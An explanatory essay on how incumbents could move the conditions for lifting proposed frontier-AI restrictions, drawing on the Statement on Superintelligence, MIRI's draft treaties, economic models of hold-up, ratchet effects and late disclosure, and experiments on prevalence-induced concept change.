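# How incumbents can move the conditions for lifting AI restrictions

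## What it means to move a lift condition

Several current proposals would have governments restrict the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) until certain conditions are met. These include scientific agreement that more powerful systems will be safe, reliable monitoring of the chips that train them, and public consent. Such a restriction has no end date, so it lasts until somebody decides that the conditions have been met. Whoever decides may also have reasons to want the restriction to continue, and can then make the conditions harder as those trying to meet them get close. Members of a club are in the same position when they judge whether an outsider has qualified to join, as in the World Trade Organization and the European Union.

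A lift condition is a stated requirement that, once met, ends or loosens a restriction. The applicant is the party that must meet the condition, and the certifier is the person or body that decides whether the applicant has met it. An incumbent is a state or company already inside the favoured group that has a say over when others may join the group or escape a restriction. It can have that say by being the certifier, appointing the certifier, or holding a veto over the certifier's decisions.

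### Three moves

A hypothetical treaty forbids training runs above a certain size. It lifts the ban for a developer once the developer's existing model refuses 95% of requests for help with biological weapons in a fixed test and an independent auditor approves the developer's monitoring. After two years of work, one developer's model refuses 94%.

The treaty's council could now raise the threshold by keeping the same measure but requiring a higher score, say 99%. It could reinterpret a condition by reading the same words more strictly. For example, it could decide that auditors paid by the developer no longer count as "independent", although it accepted such auditors in the first year. Or it could add a condition to the original ones, such as a funded plan for the workers whom the next model would displace.

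Some of these changes are easier to see than others. A new number appears in the text, where anyone can read it, and somebody usually has to vote for it. Reinterpretation doesn't change the text. The council can add a condition even while agreeing that the developer met all the original ones.

The council might also be right each time. For example, testers may have found that the few requests that get through are the most dangerous ones, or a paid auditor may have missed something serious. A change is goalpost-shifting only if it alters what counts as meeting a condition after the other party has begun to work towards it, without a reason that the original purpose supports.

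### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The petition, which has 71,390 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

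Read literally, "not lifted before" makes scientific agreement and public consent necessary for lifting the prohibition but not sufficient, so neither is a lift condition. A government could accept that both exist and still keep the prohibition without contradicting the text.

There is also no certifier, procedure or numerical threshold for establishing consensus. A vote of national academies, an international panel or a survey of published researchers could settle whether consensus exists, but each would draw on a different group of people. Somebody would have to decide whether to count employees of AI developers, who know the systems best and have the most money at stake.

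The count is just as open. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences. In it, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more, supposing that AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. If consensus means a simple majority who put the risk below one in ten, the field had it in 2023. If it means nine researchers in ten who put the risk below one in a hundred, the field was nowhere near. (The survey did not ask whether development "will be done safely", so it can only illustrate how much depends on the cut-off.)

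"Strong public buy-in" has the same gaps, and it also doesn't specify which public. The institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, draws on a poll of Americans only. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Much of the public's answer therefore depends on the scientists' answer, so whoever decides whether scientists have reached consensus will also partly decide whether there is public buy-in. The signature total doesn't measure buy-in, because it counts only opponents of a rush to superintelligence.

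The wording has already drifted, with no sign of bad faith. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords who supports the prohibition, restates the first condition in his early 2026 opinion article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* as consensus that the work "can be done safely and controllably", where the original has "will be done". His version is easier to meet, because it requires only that safe development be technically possible, not that every developer, including the careless ones, will actually do it safely. Hardin has the prohibition lasting until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", with no mention of scientists. A summary of the poll, quoted under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), has "until it is proven" where the press release has "scientific agreement". A certifier could defend any of these readings as what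 the signatories meant.

The definition of what would be prohibited also varies. On the petition's page, superintelligence is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while in the press release it need only outperform them at "most" such tasks, which would cover weaker systems. Governments have since added a third usage. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The petition's supporters also differ over what kind of restriction it asks for. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual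 sense".

The Future of Life Institute presents the text as a way to create common knowledge of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Two lines are enough for that, but they would be a problem if legislators copied them into law unchanged.

### Who could end the halt under the MIRI drafts

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement on 18 November 2025 as an example of what the petition's prohibition could look like in practice. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps involved in making a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

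Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They list what might show that: a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over years, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. They add that world leaders may also want to require progress on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. They discuss these conditions only in the explanatory part of the paper, and call the details "open to debate". The articles that states would sign don't include the conditions, and Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration".

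The voting rules therefore determine who can loosen or end the halt. MIRI's second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has the same training limits but very different voting rules.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
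| Changing the training limits | The technical body proposes; either Council member can veto | A majority of members present and voting, after 24 hours of seeking consensus |
| Exempting a type of training | The technical body, subject to either member's veto | Two-thirds of the Council |
| Approving a monitored training run | Written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, on site | The agency; 30 days without a reply counts as approval, but it can extend the period without limit |
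| Amending the main articles | Consensus of the Council; other parties may only recommend | One-third of all parties to open consideration, then no party may object |
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Neither text has a clause for ending the halt because it has succeeded, so that would presumably require an amendment. Under the November agreement, Washington and Beijing could together end the halt over the objections of every other party, and either could keep it going alone. Proactive Council decisions need consensus, so a member that prefers delay can withhold its agreement without giving a reason. It doesn't need to raise a threshold, reinterpret a word or add a condition, and with no lift condition in the text, nobody can show that it has moved one.

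Tightening is a little easier than loosening. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the technical body can change the training limits immediately for thirty days, after which the change lapses unless the Council approves it. The article doesn't rule out a new order when the old one lapses, though the Council can recall the Director-General.

The treaty draft makes the training limits easier to change than the ban itself. Eight of fifteen votes could raise or lower a limit, or six if only the quorum of ten attended and all of them voted. A majority could therefore relax the limits considerably without changing the main articles, though "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article need an amendment. Repealing the ban would require that no party to the treaty object, so any state, however small, could block it.

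Scher and colleagues deliberately made their text hard to loosen. In their commentary they describe it as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds", and they say the Council is small so that it can adapt quickly. They also acknowledge that overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions if nobody checked them. It is coherent to treat a mistaken lift as worse than a mistaken delay if a premature release could end in extinction, since a delay would only forgo some years of benefits. But an applicant that has solved the problem cannot appeal to any body above the two governments, which may not want to let it through.

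The articles do contain lift conditions for smaller matters. A chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop production until the technical body declares that "acceptable tracking and monitoring measures" are in place, but the articles do not define "acceptable". The rules for "Protective Actions", which run from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, are stricter. A state that takes such action must publish the conditions on which it will stop, and commit to stopping once they are met. Both drafts have this rule, but the Council does not have to publish conditions for ending the halt as a whole.

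Withdrawal offers little relief. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable all its large AI chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards.

### What binds anyone in December 2026

The petition, the agreement and the treaty draft are all proposals. As of December 2026, no binding international rule restricts frontier AI development until stated conditions are met. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposal was missing, and diplomacy since then has pursued other aims. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an AI forum due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that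 the two sides left without a binding AI agreement. In November, after a further meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not limit the development of AI.

Other restrictions are still only proposals. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the call and pressed for practical solutions. That same week, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits. The American bill that Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders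 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* would impose a permanent national ban. Because the ban would have no exit condition, an incumbent could move only the definition of superintelligence.

### Who the incumbents would be

If something like the November agreement came into force, the leading incumbents would be the United States and China. Their interests towards every other country would largely coincide. An inspector from either could refuse to allow a training run in Brazil or France, and any sale of chip-making equipment, even between parties to the agreement, would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. They would keep that control if the restrictions continued.

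The United States and China would each be both incumbent and applicant towards the other, but they would gain differently from delay. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt "cedes the U.S. technological lead", which they put at around six months over the nearest Chinese company. A halt would keep the United States from pulling further ahead, and a veto over resumption would let China wait until it had caught up in chips or talent. The United States would begin with more to gain from resuming, but that would reverse if Chinese developers looked more likely to meet the conditions first. Both countries would also forgo whatever more capable AI could do for their economies and armed forces. A state therefore has the strongest interest in delay when it expects lifting the restrictions to help its rival more than itself.

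Leading companies would hold a less obvious advantage. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models in existence by mid-2025 had already used more training computation than the proposed limit allows. Those models would be exempt. Their owners could keep selling access to them and retrain them lightly, within a separate limit of 10²³ operations, while a newcomer could not legally train an equivalent model from scratch. The exemption is practical, because many of these models are freely downloadable and nobody can recall them, but it would still be worth money to the companies that own them.

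Such a company would most like early release for itself and late release for everyone else, so it has reason to favour conditions that it can afford to meet and smaller rivals cannot, such as very costly testing. Neither draft gives companies a vote, so they would have to work through governments. Hunt writes that nations already "desperately compete to secure investment from the AI companies".

### Telling revision from goalpost-shifting

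Standards sometimes ought to change, so an applicant's complaint that a standard has moved proves little. Four questions help distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones: whether the change follows from new evidence, whether it serves the restriction's stated purpose, whether it also binds the incumbent, and whether the certifier would have made it if the applicant had been further from meeting the standard.

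The MIRI training limit is a cap, not a lift condition, but it gives a clean example of a change. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, and a council that wanted to hold capability steady would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³. The draft bans research into such algorithms, so the real trend might be slower, but it also provides for tests on newly trained models, which would reveal the trend and supply new evidence. Lowering the limit would also fit its purpose, because the drafters would rather limit capability directly and use computation as a stand-in. The new cap would bind American and Chinese developers alike, except for the models they already own, and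 the improvement in algorithms that justified it would happen whether or not any developer was close to the limit.

The questions about evidence and purpose determine whether there is a good reason for the change. A change that fails either one is goalpost-shifting by definition. The other two questions help show whether the good reason is the incumbent's real reason. An incumbent that exempts itself may have a sound excuse, as with models that nobody can withdraw, but it owes an explanation for the exemption.

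The purpose question rules out little when the purpose is vague. In the invented treaty, a plan for displaced workers has nothing to do with biological weapons, so the added condition fails. The same condition would pass easily under a halt meant to last until AI is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", with unemployment on the list of things leaders may wish to address, and so would almost any other condition.

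It is even harder to tell whether the certifier would have made the same change if the applicant had been further from passing, because nobody can observe that. One can instead check whether anyone raised the concern before the applicant got close, and whether the certifier applied the same change to applicants with no chance of passing. Timing alone is weak evidence, because people seldom look hard at a pass mark of 95% until somebody scores 94%, and a model good enough to nearly pass a test is also the first one able to expose the test's flaws.

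## Formal models of why the bar moves

An incumbent may have a good reason to change a condition late, but economic models show why an incumbent without one would also wait. An applicant cannot recover the money and time it spends on complying, so it will accept more demands near the end than it would have at the start.

### Hold-up

Suppose entry to a club is worth 10 to an applicant and the stated requirement costs 6 to meet, so the applicant expects to gain 4. Once it has spent the 6, it can't get that money back, but entry is still worth 10. The incumbent can then demand up to 10 more, and the applicant is no worse off paying than walking away. If the incumbent takes the full 10, the applicant has paid 16 for something worth 10. Economists use the term hold-up for demanding more from a partner whose costs are already sunk.

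The incumbent can demand more as the applicant's work proceeds. An applicant that has spent nothing would accept at most 4 on top of the stated requirement. After spending 3 it would accept 7, and after spending all 6 it would accept 10. An incumbent that wants to extract as much as possible therefore does best to wait until the applicant has almost qualified.

An applicant that foresees this never starts, and both sides lose what the deal would have brought them. Even if the incumbent would demand only half of the 10, the applicant would give up 11 in total, so it would still stay out. If the applicant is unsure whether the incumbent will demand the full 10, it should start only if it thinks the chance is 40% or less.

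In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), Klein, Crawford and Alchian traced the danger to investments that are worth much less outside the relationship. If the applicant in the example could withdraw and sell its new monitoring equipment for 4, it would refuse any extra demand above 6. Applicants are therefore less exposed to extra demands when a condition requires them to build things they could use anyway than when it requires things that matter only to the certifier.

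Contracts are the obvious protection against hold-up, but economists have disagreed about how well they work. The standard case is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. *The holdup game* (2020) recounts that Ronald Coase considered hold-up as a reason for the purchase but rejected that explanation because he thought contracts could generally deal with such threats. Benjamin Klein replied that Coase's view of contracting was "too simplified". Klein later offered an explanation of why hold-ups happen even when the parties foresee them. As Peter Klein summarises it in *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009), the parties leave gaps in their contracts on purpose because filling every gap would cost more than it is worth.

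The phrase "acceptable tracking and monitoring measures" in the MIRI draft is a gap of this sort. A further reason for leaving it open was that nobody can yet specify every test a future monitoring system should pass, but an incumbent can still exploit the gap.

### The ratchet effect

In the ratchet effect, good performance today leads to a harder target tomorrow. The effect depends on what an applicant has revealed, rather than on what it has spent, as in hold-up. The usual example is Soviet planning, in which a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who knows how planners will revise the target and weighs this year's bonus against harder targets later.

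An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A factory can make 110 units a year, and its first target is 100. The manager earns 1 for each unit above target and loses 1 for each unit below, and each unit beyond 100 takes extra effort, which he counts as a loss of 0.5. If the target stayed at 100 for five years, he would make 110 every year and end up 25 ahead. If each year's target equals the previous year's output, making 110 every year earns him a bonus of 10 in the first year and nothing afterwards, which leaves him 15 behind. His best plan is to make exactly 100 for four years and 110 in the last, which leaves him 5 ahead. The planner loses 40 units and learns what the factory can make only in the last year, too late to use the information.

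Weitzman took the rule for revising targets as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption because planners in practice rarely commit to such a rule. In their model, a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner sets a bonus scheme, observes the firm's output, and then sets a new scheme for a second period.

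The planner pays a low-productivity firm only enough to keep it operating. A high-productivity firm on the same terms makes a profit because it produces more cheaply. But a planner who knows that the firm is highly productive can set terms that take all of that profit away. A high-productivity firm therefore produces as little as a low-productivity one if it would gain more later by leaving the planner unsure than it would lose now by holding back.

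A bigger bonus in the first period usually makes holding back more expensive, but the planner may have to pay a great deal. Freixas and colleagues work out an example in which costs rise with the square of output. If both periods count equally and the strong firm is twice as productive as the weak one, the planner must offer about 1.4 times what the output is worth, net of the cost of public funds, to be certain that the strong firm reveals itself. If the strong firm is only a quarter more productive, the planner must offer about 2.2 times what the output is worth, because it is cheaper for one firm to pass for the other when the two are more alike.

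The planner might instead set terms so demanding that the weak firm cannot operate, so the strong firm can no longer pass as weak. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy even when the planner would want both firms to operate if there were only one period. An incumbent could similarly set a very high bar to find out which applicants are capable, and so keep out weaker ones that would have been worth admitting.

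For lift conditions, the ratchet effect mainly gives applicants a reason to hide how far they can exceed a standard. In the hypothetical treaty with a 95% pass mark, a developer that submitted a model refusing 99% of dangerous requests would show the council that 99% is achievable. If the developer expects further rounds of testing, it has reason to submit a version that scores 95% instead. The council then sets its standards without knowing what is possible, and the public gets a less safe model than the developer could have supplied. A developer far ahead of its competitors might still submit its best model, because a 99% pass mark would hurt its competitors more.

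Laffont and Tirole (1988) linked the problem to discretion, which lets one party use whatever the other reveals. They found that when firms' ability varies continuously and only short-term contracts are available, no first-period scheme induces every type of firm to reveal its ability.

Revising a target based on results is not always harmful. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987) considers managers who receive a fixed bonus for reaching a target and more for exceeding it. These managers understate their capacity only under certain conditions, and planners can use a ratchet to make them reveal how fast average capacity is growing.

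It also matters whether the applicant can go elsewhere. Roland and Sekkat argue in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market* that a socialist government cannot commit itself because managers have no other employer. A sizeable private sector gives them one, which makes the government's promises more credible. In laboratory tests reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. A developer under a worldwide halt would have nowhere else to go.

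### A hard task revealed late

In both hold-up and the ratchet effect, the requirement changes. *Moving the goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) showed that an applicant can have much the same experience even when the requirement stays fixed.

The model has a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it. The task's difficulty is the length of time the agent must work to complete it. This is fixed at the outset, but only the principal knows it. She has no extra money to offer, so she can influence the agent only through what she tells him and when. He knows her disclosure policy and takes it into account.

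This example uses illustrative numbers, not Ely and Szydlowski's, and omits discounting (giving less weight to later gains and losses). The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and loses 1 for each month of work. An easy task takes 6 months and leaves him 4 ahead. A hard task takes 14 months and leaves him 4 behind, so he would refuse it if he knew it was hard.

The principal says nothing about the difficulty until the agent has worked for 4 months. If the task is hard, she tells him then. He has 10 months left for a reward of 10, so he is exactly indifferent between quitting and continuing. He has no reason to stop, and he finishes. A day later, he would strictly prefer to continue. If she had told him after 2 months, he would have had 12 months left for the same reward and would have quit.

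The agent can work all this out before he starts. If *p* is the probability that the task is easy, his expected gain is 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4. This is negative when *p* is below one half, so he starts only if he thinks the task is at least 50% likely to be easy.

If he is more pessimistic than that, the principal has to tell him something at the outset. Suppose she has 100 agents, each with a separate task, and everyone knows that 30 of the tasks are easy. She could immediately tell 40 of the 70 agents with hard tasks that their tasks are hard, and encourage the other 60 agents. Each encouraged agent then knows he is one of 60, half of whom have easy tasks, which is just enough for him to start.

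| What the principal discloses | Agents who start | Agents who finish | Agents' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at the outset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every task's difficulty at the outset | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| 40 hard tasks at the outset, the other 30 after month 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The principal doubles the number of finished tasks by waiting to reveal part of the truth. The agents gain nothing overall, because the 30 with hard tasks lose as much as the 30 with easy tasks gain.

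Agents can refuse to start, which limits how often a principal can lead them into work that costs more than the reward. De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, calculate this limit in a version with two rounds of work. An easy task takes one round and a hard task takes two, which together cost more than the reward. If the reward is *R* and each round costs *c*, the principal can lead at most a share (*R* − *c*)/*c* of agents into doing both rounds. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 6 per round, that share is two-thirds. Those agents lose 2 each, and the remaining third must gain 4 each for starting to be worthwhile to any agent.

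Some agents may do the second round without needing to. With the same numbers, an agent who cannot tell whether he has finished will keep working as long as he thinks the chance that he has finished is 40% or less. Liu (2021), in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, notes that the principal in Ely and Szydlowski's model can withhold information to keep the agent working even after she knows that the task is complete. In Liu's own model she cannot do this, because both sides can see when the task is complete. A public numerical score gives an applicant the same protection, but if the condition is "broad scientific consensus", the applicant depends on whoever announces that it has been met.

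### The difference between late news and a new requirement

In Ely and Szydlowski's *Moving the goalposts*, the task's difficulty is fixed before the agent begins, and he agrees to start knowing how likely it is to be hard. Despite the paper's title, the principal never changes what counts as finishing.

Now suppose that every task takes 6 months, and that after month 4 the principal adds 8 months to the requirement. The agent is in the same position as before, with 10 months to go and a reward of 10, and again he finishes. But this principal can do this to every agent, including those who would otherwise have had an easy task. She could also add another 9 months after month 13, when he has one month left, and he would again face 10 months of work for a reward of 10. He can lose at most 4 if the bar is fixed, but his losses have no such limit if she can change it at will, and he should not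 start if he expects her to use that power.

The two cases feel alike to an applicant, so its sense of betrayal is poor evidence of which one it is in. Knowing whether the longer requirement existed before the work began would help distinguish them. A certifier could prove that it did if it had lodged a complete, dated copy of its criteria with a third party. The remedies also differ, because publishing the full criteria at the start prevents late disclosure but does not by itself stop anyone from changing them later. A certifier may still have an honest reason to keep a metric secret or rotate it, since this can stop applicants from gaming it.

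A certifier of frontier AI might also not know how hard the task is. No government can say today how many years it will take to show that a much more capable system is safe, so it has no private knowledge of the difficulty that it could disclose later. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, studies a two-stage project in which neither side knows at the outset how quickly the work will go. In that setting, the initial disclosure that Ely and Szydlowski's principal relies on cannot provide extra encouragement.

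*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) also assumes that neither side knows at the start how hard the problem is. As the agent works without success, both sides come to believe it is harder than they had hoped. In the version that isolates this effect, the principal has to offer the agent a growing share of the reward to keep him working. So a principal who wants the work done responds to unexpected difficulty by improving the terms. A safety certifier could do this by permitting limited use of the system or sharing the cost of testing, though it cannot simply lower the pass mark because applicants find it hard. If an incumbent responds to difficulty only with further demands, that is some evidence that it does not much want the applicant to finish.

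### When the incumbent gains from delay

In the models of hold-up, planning and late disclosure, the party with the power wants the other side to do the work. The incumbent in a hold-up can collect only from an applicant that has come forward, the Soviet planner needs output, and Ely and Szydlowski's principal needs effort. Each limits its demands because asking for too much could mean that nobody takes part.

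Suppose that each new member brings the incumbent a benefit of 3. If applicants learn that the incumbent always adds a requirement costing 5 at the end, they will stay away, because the total cost of 11 exceeds the 10 that entry is worth to them. The incumbent then loses 3 for every applicant it deters. Suppose instead that each applicant is a rival whose entry would leave the incumbent worse off by 3. The incumbent now avoids a loss of 3 for every applicant that stays away, so it benefits from deterring them.

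The upper limit on late demands also disappears. In ordinary hold-up, the incumbent asks for no more than 10, because at 11 the applicant would leave and the incumbent would collect nothing. An incumbent that wants to keep the applicant out can ask for 11, or for something impossible, as long as it can present the demand as reasonable.

Payment could sometimes solve this. If entry is worth 10 to the applicant and costs the incumbent only 3, the applicant can pay the incumbent 5 and leave both better off, so the incumbent should want the entry to go through. This works poorly between military rivals, because the incumbent may lose as much from the applicant's entry as the applicant gains, and then no payment would benefit both. It also works poorly when the condition concerns safety, since selling exemptions would defeat the condition's purpose.

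Some incumbents benefit from an applicant's efforts to qualify but would rather not admit it, as a club might like the reforms a candidate makes. Similarly, the startup in Senkov's model benefits for as long as an investor keeps paying, whether or not the project succeeds. But it cannot withhold all information, because the investor can refuse to begin. If the project looks attractive enough, the startup need only promise to report when it is complete. If not, it must also promise to disclose by a fixed date if the first stage is unfinished, so that the investor can stop. An incumbent that wants continued reform would likewise have to offer something along the way, such as a dated review or a partial benefit. An incumbent that only wants the restriction to last need not offer anything, because the restriction stays in place if the applicant refuses to begin.

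Under a halt on frontier AI, a government that expected its rival to benefit more from resumption would be in that position, and so would an honest certifier that believed an early release could be catastrophic. Both would prefer delay, and a model that contains only their payoffs would predict the same behaviour from both. The models can therefore show when to expect resistance to lifting a restriction, but not whether the resistance is justified.

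An incumbent's reluctance to bind itself can have several explanations. Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner always does at least as well by committing in advance, because it could commit to whatever it would have done anyway. They suggest that planners still don't commit because others may not believe the commitment, a detailed plan for every future situation takes a lot of work to write, and the planner may learn things later that it would want to use. An incumbent that gains from delay has another reason. Publicly committing to a standard that nobody can meet would reveal its aim, while a vague standard can cause the same delay without revealing it.

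### What reputation and repeated dealings can repair

An incumbent that deals with many applicants can lose future gains by cheating one of them. Suppose it gains 2 from each applicant it admits on the stated terms, but can extract an extra 10 from one applicant, after which nobody applies again. Cheating leaves it better off unless it expects at least five more applicants. If it values later gains less than immediate ones, it takes more than five to deter it.

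This protection fails when everyone knows which applicant will be last. The incumbent has no reason to protect its reputation after that applicant, so the applicant expects to be cheated and stays away. The one before it is then effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier applicant. Uncertainty about how many more will come prevents this. A trade club may expect new candidates for decades, but only a few states and companies could soon apply to build the most capable AI systems. A general decision to end a halt might happen only once.

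For reputation to work, outsiders must also be able to recognise a broken promise. When a council reinterprets a condition, future applicants may not be able to tell whether it acted in bad faith or used good judgement. This hurts honest incumbents too, because they can lose as much trust for a justified revision as for an abusive one.

Repeated dealings with a single applicant can make the ratchet effect worse. In the model by Freixas and colleagues, a firm reveals its productivity in the first period if it cares little about the second, but has more reason to hide it if it cares a lot. So a long relationship can discourage an incumbent from taking a one-time gain while also encouraging the applicant to hide its progress.

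A promise also may not outlast the people who made it. Freixas and colleagues observe that a new planner may not feel obliged to follow a predecessor's scheme. A government that wanted a long-term reputation for fairness could lose office before an applicant finished the work.

If the incumbent gains from delay, concern for its reputation encourages it to move the bar, because a record of doing so discourages applicants. Freixas and colleagues remark that when governments and firms bargain repeatedly, each side would like to be known as a tough bargainer so that it faces softer demands in future.

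Repeated dealings can still restrain such an incumbent if the applicant controls something else the incumbent values. If a year's delay is worth 3 to the incumbent and the applicant can credibly withhold trade worth 5 to it, the incumbent is better off applying the original condition. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could each retaliate by blocking the other's training runs, but that would do little to deter a government that wanted the halt to continue.

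## Experiments on shifting standards

The incumbents in these models make a condition harder to meet because they benefit from doing so. Psychologists have found that people's standards can also shift when people gain nothing from the change, and even when they are trying to keep their standards constant.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with Harvard students. In the simplest, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, in shades from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps for the other, reaching 6% by dot 351.

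Students who saw a steady mix of dots judged each shade at the end as they had at the start. Students who saw fewer blue dots began to call some shades blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Levari and colleagues named this effect, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rarer, prevalence-induced concept change.

| What the students judged | Students analysed | Share of blue, threatening or unethical items | Size of the shift |
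|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 50% to 6% | 12.5 |
| Dots, with a warning that blue would become rarer | 39 | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
| Dots, with instructions and pay | 91 | 50% to 6% | 22.0 with neither; 27.8 with instructions; 15.3 with both |
| Dots, gradual or sudden fall | 37 | 50% to 6% | 15.9 gradual; 15.3 sudden |
| Dots, with blue becoming commoner | 22 | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |
| Faces | 48 | 50% to 6% | 4.8 |
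| Research proposals | 84 | 33% to 4% | 5.1 |

The last column gives a coefficient from a statistical model of the students' answers. It measures how much more their use of the category changed over time than it did in a group whose mix stayed steady. The coefficient isn't a percentage of dots, and it can be safely compared only with others in the same row.

The study with 91 students is the most useful for anyone hoping to prevent the shift. Levari and colleagues asked some of the students to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, but this did not reduce the shift. Others heard the same request and could also win one of five $10 bonuses for consistency. Their coefficient was about 30% lower than that of students who got neither the request nor the chance of a bonus, but the category still widened. The bonuses were small, so a larger reward might have reduced the shift further.

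In the study of proposals, students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short descriptions of experiments. Some were harmless, some were outrageous, and others were ambiguous, such as giving people an itch-causing plant described as a remedy for itching. As the outrageous proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Of the seven studies, this one is the closest to a certifier's work, because the students read each proposal at their own pace and decided whether the experiment could go ahead.

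The experiments show that the students judged inconsistently, but not that their later standard was worse than their earlier one. There is no correct answer to where blue begins, and Levari and colleagues accept that some categories ought to stretch. A shopper who finds few yellow bananas should start to count speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Inconsistency still matters when an applicant has been working towards the earlier standard.

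### A certifier judging ever safer systems

One influential explanation is range-frequency theory, which Albrecht and Spektor summarise in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025). In this theory, people judge a case partly by where it lies between the mildest and most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among them all.

Suppose an official scores an AI model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very harmful). The official considers how far up this range a reply falls and what share of replies it is worse than, and calls it dangerous when the average of the two exceeds one half. At first the replies are spread evenly, so the cut-off is 50. The developer then improves the model until only 6% of replies score above 50, with the rest spread evenly below. A reply that scores 35 is still 35% of the way up the range, but it is now worse than about 66% of replies, so its average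 is just over one half. The cut-off has dropped to about 35, and the official flags about 35% of replies instead of the 6% that the original cut-off would flag.

A fixed pass mark does not prevent this. In the hypothetical treaty that requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests, graders have to decide whether a vague or half-helpful answer counts as a refusal. If they reinterpret the standard without meaning to, becoming stricter about such answers as the blatant failures disappear, a model could keep scoring 94% while becoming safer.

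The graders might have good reason to be stricter. A half-helpful answer from a more capable model may really help somebody build a weapon, even though the same sort of answer from its predecessor gave no help. But then the graders should be able to say what changed about the answers, other than that worse ones had become rare.

Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, suggested that institutions may need safeguards against the shift, since being aware of it does not prevent it. He said in a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that "no one yet knows" what would prevent it.

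Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found part of an answer. In other experiments, people become less likely to report a target when it is rare. Screeners in a simulated airport X-ray task, for example, missed many more guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags instead of half. Lyu and colleagues suspected that the results differed because only some experiments told people about their mistakes. They had 51 online participants judge dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. When blue dots became rare, participants widened what they counted as blue if they got no feedback, as the Harvard students had, but narrowed it if they did.

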